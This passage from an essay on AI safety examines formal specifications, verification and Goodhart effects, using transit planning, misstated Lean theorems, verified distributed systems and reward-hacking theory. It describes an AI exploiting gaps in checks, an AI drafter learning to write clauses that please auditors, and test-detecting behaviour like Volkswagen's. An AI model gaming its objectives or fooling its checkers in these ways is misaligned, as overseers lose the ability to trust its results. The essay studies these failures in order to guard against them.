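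A specification about outcomes also needs a world model, which has to account for people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest that the world model could instead specify a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to confirm that the specification holds for all of them. For a delivery robot, the model might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to three metres per second. The robot would then have to keep its distance for every such movement, and the model would not need to explain why pedestrians move as they do.

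This approach, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, seems to be the best available way to protect people without learning about them. One drawback is caution, since the robot must allow for pedestrians who throw themselves in front of it. The approach is also much better suited to keeping people safe than to serving them, because you can't tell which bus route passengers would like from a list of everything they might do.

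### Verification and validation

Verification asks whether an output meets the specification. Validation asks whether the specification was what people wanted in the first place.

A program can do the verification. One standard method is model checking, which *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes as a search for a counterexample. To verify "never a collision", the checker searches for a possible run of the system that includes a collision. The system fails if the checker finds such a run and passes if the checker shows that none exists.

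The result is only as good as the model of the world behind it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe over $n$ steps of the model. The probability that it will be safe over $n$ steps in reality is then at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If the error rate is one in a thousand and the proof has a thousand steps, this comes to only about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

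Validation is harder to automate because it compares the specification with the intended goal, which nobody has written down. Someone has to read the specification, or look at what it produces, and notice that something is missing. An AI without a model of humans can't help much with this. However, outsiders and regulators can read a written specification and object to it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an important advantage over training procedures that the public cannot inspect.

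### Planning a city's transit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagined using a powerful AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They wanted to know when people should trust a design that looks good to them. Their example also helps show what it takes to write the goal down.

Suppose the city wants short journeys and has a fixed budget $B$. Let $D_{ij}$ be the number of daily trips from place $i$ to place $j$, and let $\tau_{ij}$ be the time such a trip takes on a proposed network $R$. A reasonable first attempt is to choose the network that minimises

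$$T(R) = \frac{\sum D_{ij}\,\tau_{ij}(R)}{\sum D_{ij}} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{cost}(R) \le B$$

where both sums include only trips that the network can carry, since a trip with no route has no travel time.

The numbers for this city are invented. People make 100,000 trips a day, 80,000 within the centre and 20,000 to or from the outer districts. Three designs fit the budget. The times in the table cover only the ride, not the time and trouble of changing vehicles.

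| Design | Central trips | Outer trips |
|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 18 minutes, no changes | No service |
| Relay | 20 minutes, one change | 40 minutes, three changes |
| Direct | 22 minutes, no changes | 47 minutes, one change |

Downtown has the lowest average at 18 minutes, against 24 for Relay and 27 for Direct, because abandoning the outer districts removes the slowest trips from the average. The city would reject it, since 20,000 trips a day would have no service. But it would pass verification because it is within budget and has the lowest score of the three.

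The obvious repair is to count every trip. Holliday, El-Geneidy and Dudek (2024), in *Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat a trip with no route as if it took twice the longest driving time between any two places in the city. If the longest drive is 45 minutes, a missing trip counts as 90, and Downtown's average rises to

$$0.8 \times 18 + 0.2 \times 90 = 32.4$$

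Relay now wins with 24 minutes. But its outer passengers have to change three times, and Holliday's thesis mentions a widespread view that riders won't make such trips. The outer districts would be connected on the map, but almost nobody there would use the service.

Holliday adds five minutes for every change, partly for the wait and partly because passengers dislike changing even when the wait is short. With this addition, the city finally gets a sensible answer:

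| Design | Only trips carried | All trips | All trips, plus five minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 18 (best) | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| Relay | 24 | 24 (best) | 31 |
| Direct | 27 | 27 | 28 (best) |

The answer is less secure than it looks. If the outer districts accounted for only 5% of trips, Downtown would score 21.6 and Direct 23.5, and the best design would again be the one that leaves people without a bus. For an outer share of $s$, Downtown beats Direct whenever

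$$18(1-s) + 90s < 22(1-s) + 52s$$

which is true for any share below about 9.5%. Counting a missing trip as 90 minutes puts a price on excluding people, and if there are few enough of them the price is worth paying.

A requirement that can be fully met avoids this. The city could require every trip to take at most 60 minutes, counting five minutes for each change, and to involve no more than two changes. Direct passes, while Downtown and Relay fail, no matter how few people live in the outer districts. The planning program can stop at any design that passes, because reducing the average trip time further would not count as an improvement.

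Holliday's experience suggests that the way developers enforce a requirement also matters. He required his networks to connect every pair of places between which people travel, and added a penalty to the score for each failure. When he moved from small test cities to a model of Laval, Quebec, with 632 places, his programs consistently left some pairs unconnected despite the penalty. He fixed this by changing the procedure that builds routes so that it had to connect a missing pair whenever it could.

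Even if strictly enforced, the requirement covers only the trips in the data. If nobody travels from a certain district to the hospital today because no bus goes there, $D_{ij}$ is zero for that pair and the requirement does not apply. A new city has no travel records at all, so someone would have to estimate where people will want to go. The objective so far also leaves out fares, night buses and wheelchair access.

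Laval also provided a real example of a program meeting a requirement to the letter. Holliday had specified exactly 43 routes. When he asked only for the least total driving time, one of the resulting route networks had twelve tiny routes of two stops each, all along the same short stretch of street. The other routes already connected the city, and adding these was the way to reach 43 with the least extra driving time. Finding this solution did not require the neural network that Holliday had trained. A plain evolutionary search started from a plan with six of these routes and ended with ten. The route network satisfied every written constraint. Holliday noticed the problem by looking at the map, a form of validation that depended on a person knowing what bus routes are for. He concluded that in practice a planner should discard the tiny routes and treat them as a sign that 43 was too many.

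His objective also contained a weight that set the importance of passengers' time relative to the cost of driving the buses. With all the weight on passengers, the average trip in the simulation was 52% shorter than on the city's existing network, but total driving time was about 78% higher. With equal weights, trips were 33% shorter and driving time fell by 17%. A formula can't determine which of these the city should prefer, because that depends on how much its residents are willing to pay for a faster journey.

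The first version of the objective already contained a table of people's daily movements, and each repair added another fact about people. The planners had to decide how bad it is to have no bus, how much passengers dislike changing buses, how long a journey they will put up with and where they would go if they could.

These facts are far from the kind of psychological model that would help an AI deceive its overseers. Knowing that passengers count a change of bus as five minutes reveals very little about how to manipulate them. But a planner has to think of every such fact, and the list grows as the specification moves from limited properties towards comprehensive ones. According to Holliday and colleagues, real transit networks are still commonly designed by hand, which lets planners use what they know about passengers without first writing it all down.

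## Errors in written objectives, and ways of catching them

The transit planners' objective went wrong more than once, for different reasons. A specification error is any difference between a formal objective and the intended goal. Some faults outside the objective's text have the same effect, and the table covers both kinds of problem.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
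| Omitted concern | The objective leaves out something people care about. | A transit score that ignores people without a bus |
| Wrong proxy | The objective measures the wrong quantity. | The height of a block's bottom face, in place of stacking |
| Wrong model of the world | The facts or assumptions used to apply the objective are false. | Records that show no demand where there is no service |
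| Wrong translation | The author had the right rule in mind but wrote a different one in the formal language. | "Every positive whole number", written so that it includes zero |
| Faulty implementation | The program that applies the objective has a bug. | A checker that reports success after crashing |

A careful reader of the objective may spot an omitted concern, a wrong proxy or a wrong translation, but will not spot a false assumption about the world or a bug in the checker. In those last two cases, the text may be exactly what its author intended.

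### Misstated theorems

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to write an objective. A theorem puts no one's safety at stake, it usually takes a few lines to state, and mathematicians agree on what most of its words mean. If people often misstate theorems, they will probably make more errors when writing objectives for a laboratory or a city.

Many researchers now write theorems in Lean, a programming language whose proof checker is a small core program called the kernel. The kernel can verify a proof of the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one the mathematician intended.

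Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for mismatches in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure theorem-proving AI. They wrote programs to scan the problem statements for known hazards. Across 13 versions of the collections, with 10,318 problems in all, the programs raised 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, the programs also proved that something was wrong, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false.

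These figures are not an error rate. One collection appears in seven versions, so the totals count many problems several times. About half of the 398 also seem to be the mistake of writing statements as axioms, which occurs 199 times in one collection. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so an AI could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

Many of the other warnings concern arithmetic. Lean gives a value to expressions that textbooks leave undefined, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0. Someone who copies "n − 3" from a textbook without noticing this may state a different theorem when n is less than 3.

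Another statement, about repeating patterns, required N to be the smallest period of a word. The translator wrote that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and the definition in use counted zero as a period of every word. No word could satisfy the condition, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the theorem had a one-line proof that did not involve patterns.

Sometimes the mistake was there before anyone opened Lean. One problem gave the whole-number solutions of $x^2 + y^2 - 1 = 4xy$ as

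$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n, \qquad u = y - 2x$$

The values $x=0$, $y=1$ solve the equation and make $u=1$, but the left side is $\sqrt{3}$, which is not a power of $2+\sqrt{3}$. The source had swapped $x$ and $u$. The Lean version repeated this error and also failed to define $u$.

Errors like these can make an objective too strict or too loose. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with proven defects, corrected them by hand and gave both versions to two theorem-proving models. Neither model solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. One model solved three of the corrected problems and the other solved two. Repairing another collection, in which some statements were weaker than intended, lowered the models' scores.

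A safety rule that is too loose is more dangerous than one that is impossible to satisfy. When no design can pass, someone will investigate why, but a loose rule lets a bad design pass with a proof that it met the rule.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 Lean statements maintained by Google DeepMind. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, but an audit of 100 statements after release found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had changed slightly in meaning without becoming easier, four were unprovable, and three were weaker than intended. The paper treats 14 as a minimum. The sample included 43 simple statements that only test or support definitions, so the error rate may not hold for research problems.

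Contributors have corrected 291 mismatches across the library. About 83% were translation errors, in which the source was clear but the Lean version meant something else. In other cases the source had left out conditions. Attempts to formalise Paul Erdős's problem 978 showed that it needed several more conditions, including that a certain number not be a power of two.

Nearly all of these errors were in the statement. Checking can also fail, though less often. Before version 4.20, a bug let one of Lean's proof-writing commands report success when the kernel had not checked a proof in the ordinary way, and at least three proofs claimed for a DeepSeek model depended on it. Lean's developers now offer a stricter checker, Comparator, which compares the submitted statement with a trusted copy and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

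### The solution to Erdős problem 124

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many questions that mathematicians are still working on. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. Erdős sometimes stated them unclearly, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom then had to work out the most sensible version.

In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of Erdős problem 124 within hours. In the Lean Zulip discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom replied the same day that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and this was the easier one. The easier version came from two fairly obscure problem collections published in 1997. The harder version came from a 1996 paper he wrote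 with three co-authors, and the AI's proof appeared to have no bearing on it.

Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and written it down wrongly. Terence Tao, whom Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes, was more definite. He said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the answer follows from a known result. (Leaving out a condition can make a problem easier if the condition restricts what a solution may use.)

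Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation that went unnoticed until the AI found a trivial proof, but that doesn't seem quite right. The Lean statement contained one translation error, an unintended extra hypothesis, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof didn't rely on it. Otherwise the statement appears to have matched what Erdős published in 1997. If Bloom's guess is correct, the mistake that mattered was Erdős's own, and a perfect translation would have reproduced it.

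Other AI results on Erdős problems have similar complications. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which tests AI systems on 68 of the unsolved problems, reviews an earlier attempt on 353 formal statements by a system called AlphaProof Nexus. The system resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of the seven were clear successes. *Formal Conjectures* counts the same run as nine solved problems.

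Part of Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a term with more than one technical meaning. The AI proved the claim under one meaning and disproved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. Even if every proof is correct, the proofs don't establish which meaning Erdős intended.

### Verified software

Unlike pure theorems, proofs about software rely on assumptions about the networks and disks it runs on, and those assumptions can be wrong. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examines three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that their developers had proved correct with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the data can survive a crash.

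The developers of such a system write a specification, then prove that the main program satisfies it. They do not verify the shim layer, a thin layer of ordinary code that connects the program to the network and the disk. The proof depends on assumptions about how this layer behaves.

The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code, fed the systems duplicated and reordered messages, and simulated disk errors. They looked especially closely at the protocols that keep the servers in agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right. They found no bugs in the protocols but found 16 elsewhere: 11 in the shim layer, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

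Most of the shim layer's bugs came from false assumptions about the world. Chapar's verified part assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose messages or deliver them twice, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite newer data. Verdi erased its previous backup before it had safely written the next one, so a crash in between lost data. In another case, the proof did not cover memory use, and code generated from the verified program ran out of memory and crashed after another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

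The tool that ran IronFleet's verification had a basic implementation error. It stopped reading the output at the line with the number of errors, so it missed any later line reporting that the prover had crashed. When the prover crashed, any program would pass, including one that asserted something false.

One of the specification bugs was in a photo-sharing example for Chapar. A test was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post about a photo could also see the photo. Instead it checked the post again, so it could never fail.

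Experts disagreed about whether the other problem was a bug. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once. This could matter a great deal in a payment system, where a customer's computer may resend a request if the reply is slow. IronFleet's code did guard against duplicates, but the researchers disabled the guard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known that the specification did not cover this. They had promised linearizability, a standard property that, as they understood it, did not include protection against duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

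None of the 16 bugs was in a proof. Two were in the statement of what was to be proved, and the others were in what the proofs assumed about the surrounding code and tools. Three research prototypes are a small sample, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a year of reports on four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing the totals, but verification seems to have worked on the parts it covered.

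Fonseca and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. A verified component can fail only if the program contains a bug and the specification or the verifier has a gap in the same place. That is unlikely when the two mistakes are independent, as with a programmer's accidental errors. Redundancy is less reassuring when an AI searches for any program that passes verification, because the search will exploit a gap whenever that is the easiest way to pass.

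### Testing the objective

The easiest check is to try an objective on cases where people already know the right answer. If the transit planners had used their first formula to score a network that obviously abandons the outer districts, they would have seen the problem straight away. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* do this with new definitions. A definition of "prime", for example, would come with small statements to prove, such as that 7 is prime and 9 is not. Tests and supporting facts of this kind make up 36% of the library.

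A related method, negative testing, deliberately damages a working program. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables pieces of code at random and reruns the verification. If the damaged program still passes, the specification does not cover whatever the missing code did. On three functions in IronFleet, the tool took an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, to find changes that disabled the protection against duplicates and still passed.

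They also looked for absurd consequences of the specification. When they combined it with the specification of a simple counter, they proved that a single request could change the counter to any value, so something was clearly missing.

However, they tried these methods on a gap they had already found. Their tool depends on a developer to choose which functions to damage, and the counter test depends on someone suspecting that repeated requests might matter. Negative testing also needs a working program that does more than its specification requires. A team asking an AI for something new, such as a city's first good transit plan, does not have such a program.

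Another kind of test checks whether an objective can be satisfied trivially, either because doing nothing satisfies it or because its assumptions contradict each other. Programs can find many such cases without information about what the author meant. The scanning programs of Ammanamanchi and colleagues found concrete counterexamples for 79 of the statements they checked. *Formal Conjectures* goes further by regularly running AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, on its statements. People who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find mistakes in the statements.

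This test can miss a statement that is weaker than intended but still too hard for the prover. The error may then go unnoticed until a stronger system solves the statement. In mathematics this does little harm, because the maintainers of the library inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand and, if the statement was wrong, correct it in the next version. When a system acts in the world, a similar error in its objective might go unnoticed until it causes damage.

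### Letting an AI write the specification

Writing and checking formal statements takes expertise and time, so people increasingly have an AI write the first draft. Most recent contributions to *Formal Conjectures* involve AI tools. Adamczewski and Bloom found no existing Lean statement for 17 of their 68 problems, so they had an AI write them, and Bloom checked each one against the original. He was unusually qualified to do this because he runs the website the problems came from. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test built on 492 conjectures about number sequences that AI translated into Lean, reports that some of its statements are probably wrong.

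AI can also give limited help with checking. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked two language models to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems for which the researchers knew the answers. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. It was fairly good at noticing missing content but poor at noticing when a translation had changed the meaning. For ordinary software, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI-written tests meant to repair weak test suites were defective 61.9% of the time, rejecting the correct solution.

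Even if AI gets much better at drafting formal objectives, using an AI drafter reintroduces the need to model people, to a degree that depends on the subject. A drafter translating "density" in an Erdős problem has to choose the definition Erdős meant from several. In number theory, knowing how mathematicians use words is probably enough to do this well. But if a city asks for a transit system that does not isolate elderly residents, the drafter has to work out how far an 80-year-old will walk to a stop, whether a bus every two hours counts as a service, and which borderline cases would upset people.

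The drafter could also learn to please the auditors. If developers train the drafter on whether auditors approve its drafts, then a clause that permits too much but reads well enough to be approved earns the same reward as a sound clause. This is preference learning again, with specifications as the output. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping auditors' verdicts out of the drafter's training and using a drafter that isn't much cleverer than the auditors. It also helps that a specification is usually shorter and simpler than whatever it specifies.

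### Dalrymple's plan

That advantage is central to Safeguarded AI, a plan by Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. He describes it in *A list of core AI safety problems*. The specification would rule out catastrophes and perhaps set a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than cover everything people value. AI systems of roughly human ability would do much of the work of turning scientific knowledge into formal models and connecting ordinary concepts to physical events. People would audit the models and the specification.

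A much more powerful AI, confined to a secure computer, would then search for a plan and a proof that it meets the specification. Dalrymple expects these plans to be too complicated for people to check directly, but he thinks people can check the requirements, which are generally far simpler than an engineering blueprint.

He also wants to limit the harm a faulty specification could do. The specification would have a pass mark of about 98%, since the AI could otherwise seek more certainty by gaining more power. It would also cover the whole course of events, including the AI's own actions, so that a good final result could not justify every means of reaching it. Plans would lose points for pushing the world away from the path it would have taken without powerful AI. The system would shut down after a set time so that people could change course.

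People would still look at simulations of what a plan would do, but only to find safety properties that the specification had missed, not to score the plan. For example, if a plan for clean water met every written requirement but dried up a lake in the simulation, a reviewer who objected would propose a rule about lake levels. Other people would audit the rule, and the search would start again with the rule included. The AI would never be rewarded for a reviewer's approval. Dalrymple argues that this removes the usual way AI systems learn to produce outputs that fool people.

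This seems right for training, and it improves on asking people to approve plans. But the reviewers can see only what the simulation contains. If Chapar's developers had simulated their system on a network that never lost or repeated a message, they could have watched it for years without seeing the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Reviewing simulated consequences can reveal an omitted concern, but it is much less likely to reveal a wrong model of the world, since the simulation uses the same model.

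One commenter doubted that the verification was possible even in principle, because a realistic model of the world has too many states to check. Dalrymple replied that a simplified model can still give a trustworthy upper limit on the risk. If that limit were too high to justify using the plan, the plan would never leave the secure computer and the project would fail harmlessly. He conceded that existing methods probably won't scale well, and said that the hard part is building a good framework for modelling the world.

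Another reader asked about harms that nobody knows how to specify, such as AI-generated persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. To forbid this, the specification would seem to need a complete account of which arguments are sound. A defender of the proposal replied that the powerful AI would argue only that its plan satisfies the specification, which is a factual claim. Arguments about values would happen earlier, while people wrote the specification with help from AI no smarter than they are. The penalty for changing the course of the world would also discourage propaganda, if the model left human behaviour largely uncertain.

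The reader then asked how anyone would define that penalty when every useful action has countless effects on the future. The next reply admitted at the start that it did not answer the question directly. The objection looks serious, because a penalty for disturbing the world is itself a written objective and can contain any kind of error in the table.

### When debugging selects for hidden flaws

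Under Dalrymple's plan, the AI is no longer scored on human approval, but people still decide when the specification is good enough to use. They revise it when they see a problem and stop when they see none. This process selects for flaws that people don't notice, which *Thoughts on Human Models* calls outer-loop optimisation.

Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan, an 85% chance of a plan with a flaw that reviewers can see, and a 5% chance of a plan with a flaw they can't see. The reviewers reject every visible flaw, and the developers keep trying until a plan gets through. If $g$ is the chance of a sound plan and $h$ the chance of a hidden flaw, the probability that an accepted plan has a hidden flaw is

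$$\frac{h}{g+h} = \frac{0.05}{0.10+0.05} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Hidden flaws are rare in any single attempt, but a third of accepted plans contain one, even though the AI knows nothing about the reviewers and nobody is trying to deceive them.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. Developers can do better if they find and fix the cause of a flaw. If their repairs raise the chance of a sound plan to 60% and leave the chance of a hidden flaw at 5%, only about 8% of accepted plans are bad. They can do worse if they patch a symptom and leave its cause, because this turns a visible flaw into a hidden one. If such patches raise the chance of a hidden flaw to 25% while the chance of a sound plan stays at 10%, about 71% of accepted plans are bad.

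The pressure is stronger on a system that models people. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who prepares by studying past tests, whose marks go up but become a poorer guide to how well the student knows the subject. A system that has learned what reviewers like can directly increase $h$ in the formula, while one that knows nothing about them produces hidden flaws only by accident.

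Developers could have some reviewers examine only the final version of the specification. This would be closer to an independent audit, and it would help most if these reviewers had different expertise from the earlier ones and looked for different things. But if they find a flaw and the developers revise the specification to fix it, those reviewers have become part of the revision process too, and the next audit needs someone new.

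## Goodhart effects: how optimisation magnifies a small error

Developers who keep retrying until a plan passes review accept hidden flaws more often than their system produces them. Searching for a high score similarly selects for errors in the score. The search finds good candidates, but it also finds candidates whose scores are too high, and these overestimates tend to grow as the search becomes more thorough. This growing gap between the proxy and the intended goal is the Goodhart effect, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control.

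### Four mechanisms

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly. If a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds once each with a noisy instrument, the top result probably comes from a good compound that also had a lucky reading. A second test of that compound will usually give a lower reading.

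In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range fails outside it. Adding a little carbon to iron makes it stronger, but adding several per cent produces cast iron, which is brittle. An engineer who had only seen low-carbon steel might expect more carbon to make it even stronger.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. A high barometer reading usually means fair weather, but pushing the needle up won't stop the rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for chatbots. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model could learn to favour length, and training against it would produce longer answers that are no better.

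Adversarial Goodhart requires someone or something that works against the proxy. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. When the proxy is a person's judgement, this kind of failure is more likely if the AI can model people. But Volkswagen's software fooled a test procedure without modelling anyone, and an AI could do the same to an automatic checker.

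*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes regressional Goodhart as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it gets stronger.

### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose engineers have 1,000 candidate designs. Each design has a true value $V$, which they can't see, and a proxy score $U$, which includes an error $X$:

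$$U = V + X$$

Suppose also that $V$ and $X$ are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winning design scores about

$$3.24 \times 1.41 \approx 4.6$$

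True value and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each makes up half of it. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.3. That is much better than the average of 0 for a design picked at random, but worse than the 3.24 the engineers would get if they could see the true values. They could correct their estimate by halving every score, but this would not change which design wins.

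True value makes up half the score because two fairly lucky draws are more likely than one extreme draw. About one design in 470,000 has an error above 4.6, while about one in 8,700 has a true value and an error that are both above 2.3.

This changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also a symmetric hump around zero but has much heavier tails, the chance of an error above a large number $x$ is roughly $1/(\pi x)$, so about one design in 940 has an error above 300. The winner of 1,000 will typically score in the hundreds, and almost all of that will be error. For a high score $u$, the expected true value is about $2/u$, so it falls as the score rises. Averaged over the possible winning scores, the winner's expected true value is about 0.006.

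| Number of candidates | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0006 |

If the errors in the score are normally distributed, a longer search still finds better designs, but their scores exceed their true quality by a growing amount. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, searching ten times as many candidates reduces the already small gain from selection by nine tenths.

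Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They assume that true value and error are independent, that true value has a finite average, and that the error has a sufficiently heavier tail. They also require the error to be "subexponential". Roughly, this means that if the sum of two errors is enormous, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. As the required score $t$ rises without limit,

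$$E[V \mid X + V \ge t] \to E[V]$$

so selection ends up no better than a random choice.

In the proof, a candidate can reach a very high score through a huge true value, a huge error, or a moderately large amount of both. A huge error is far more common than a huge true value and, because the tails are heavy, also more likely than a moderately large amount of both. The candidates that reach that score therefore mostly have ordinary true values and huge errors. The error's tail is so flat that a slightly higher true value barely changes their chance of reaching it, so their true values resemble those of the whole population.

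Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, and true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as $t$ rises. This can fail when the error is not independent. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Mediocre candidates, with true values between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail, yet the expected true value of the selected candidates levels off. The highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large errors, because those errors vary more widely than true value does. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to pass.

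### When the effect is harmless

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify what happens to the goal as the required score rises:

| Effect | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | A higher score continues to indicate a better candidate, and the goal approaches its maximum. |
| Benign | Among top scorers, the correlation between score and goal falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum. |
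| Weak | The expected value of the goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum. |

By these definitions the example with normal errors is benign and the one with Cauchy errors is weak. A strong effect needs some link between error and goal. In the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, candidates with little true value tend to have the largest errors. The expected goal $G$ among candidates whose score $M$ exceeds $m$ is then approximately

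$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}$$

where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and a larger $b$ means a lighter tail. With $\eta = 1$ and $b = 3$, raising the required score from 10 to 100 cuts the expected goal from 0.01 to 0.0001. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, although light tails helped when the error was independent. Anyone who wants to know whether a proxy is safe therefore has to know how its errors relate to quality as well as how large they get.

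The effect is therefore harmless when errors have light tails and do not favour bad candidates, or when there is no error to magnify, as with a correctly stated theorem and a sound proof checker.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI. They think that real errors are unlikely to satisfy the narrow conditions for a better outcome, and that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. They conclude that developers must limit how far they optimise such systems. Their argument is convincing about the breaking point but less so about the default. Failing to show that an error is harmless does not show that it is harmful, and the theorems describe what happens as the required score rises without limit, which no real search achieves.

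### Objectives that leave something out

The examples so far treat error as a random number added to the score. Written objectives often fail more systematically, by omitting something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has $L$ attributes, all of which people value. The robot's objective includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

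They first show that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could improve its score by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its owners value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. These four numbers add up to the true value, and their squares may total at most 100. The system's objective contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with those two at 1 and the other two at 7, and shifts resources evenly:

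| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The site improves for a while because it had neglected revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. An owner who evaluated the system halfway through would have been pleased with it.

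The loss in this table is limited because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. By the main theorem, the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or bad for people. This usually holds if each extra unit of something is worth less than the last, or takes more resources to produce. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among all those people would find tolerable. The robot can always raise that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, so it must end up in a state people would not find tolerable.

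The result depends on competition for resources, not on how the robot searches. An objective for folding proteins on a computer leaves out nearly everything people care about, but the program can't trade air quality for a better fold unless it can affect the air. This supports the narrower version of the proposal to avoid human models, in which a system only returns designs or proofs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can keep gaining if they update the objective often enough. They have to choose the attributes that matter most at each moment, and the robot must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with the updates. This approach still needs human involvement, but people write the objective instead of giving ratings.

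### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Another approach is to look for proxies that are safe however hard a system optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, that they rank in opposite orders. If $J_1$ is the true value of a policy and $J_2$ its proxy value, the pair is hackable when some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ satisfy

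$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

An unhackable proxy may treat unequal policies as equal, but it never prefers the worse one.

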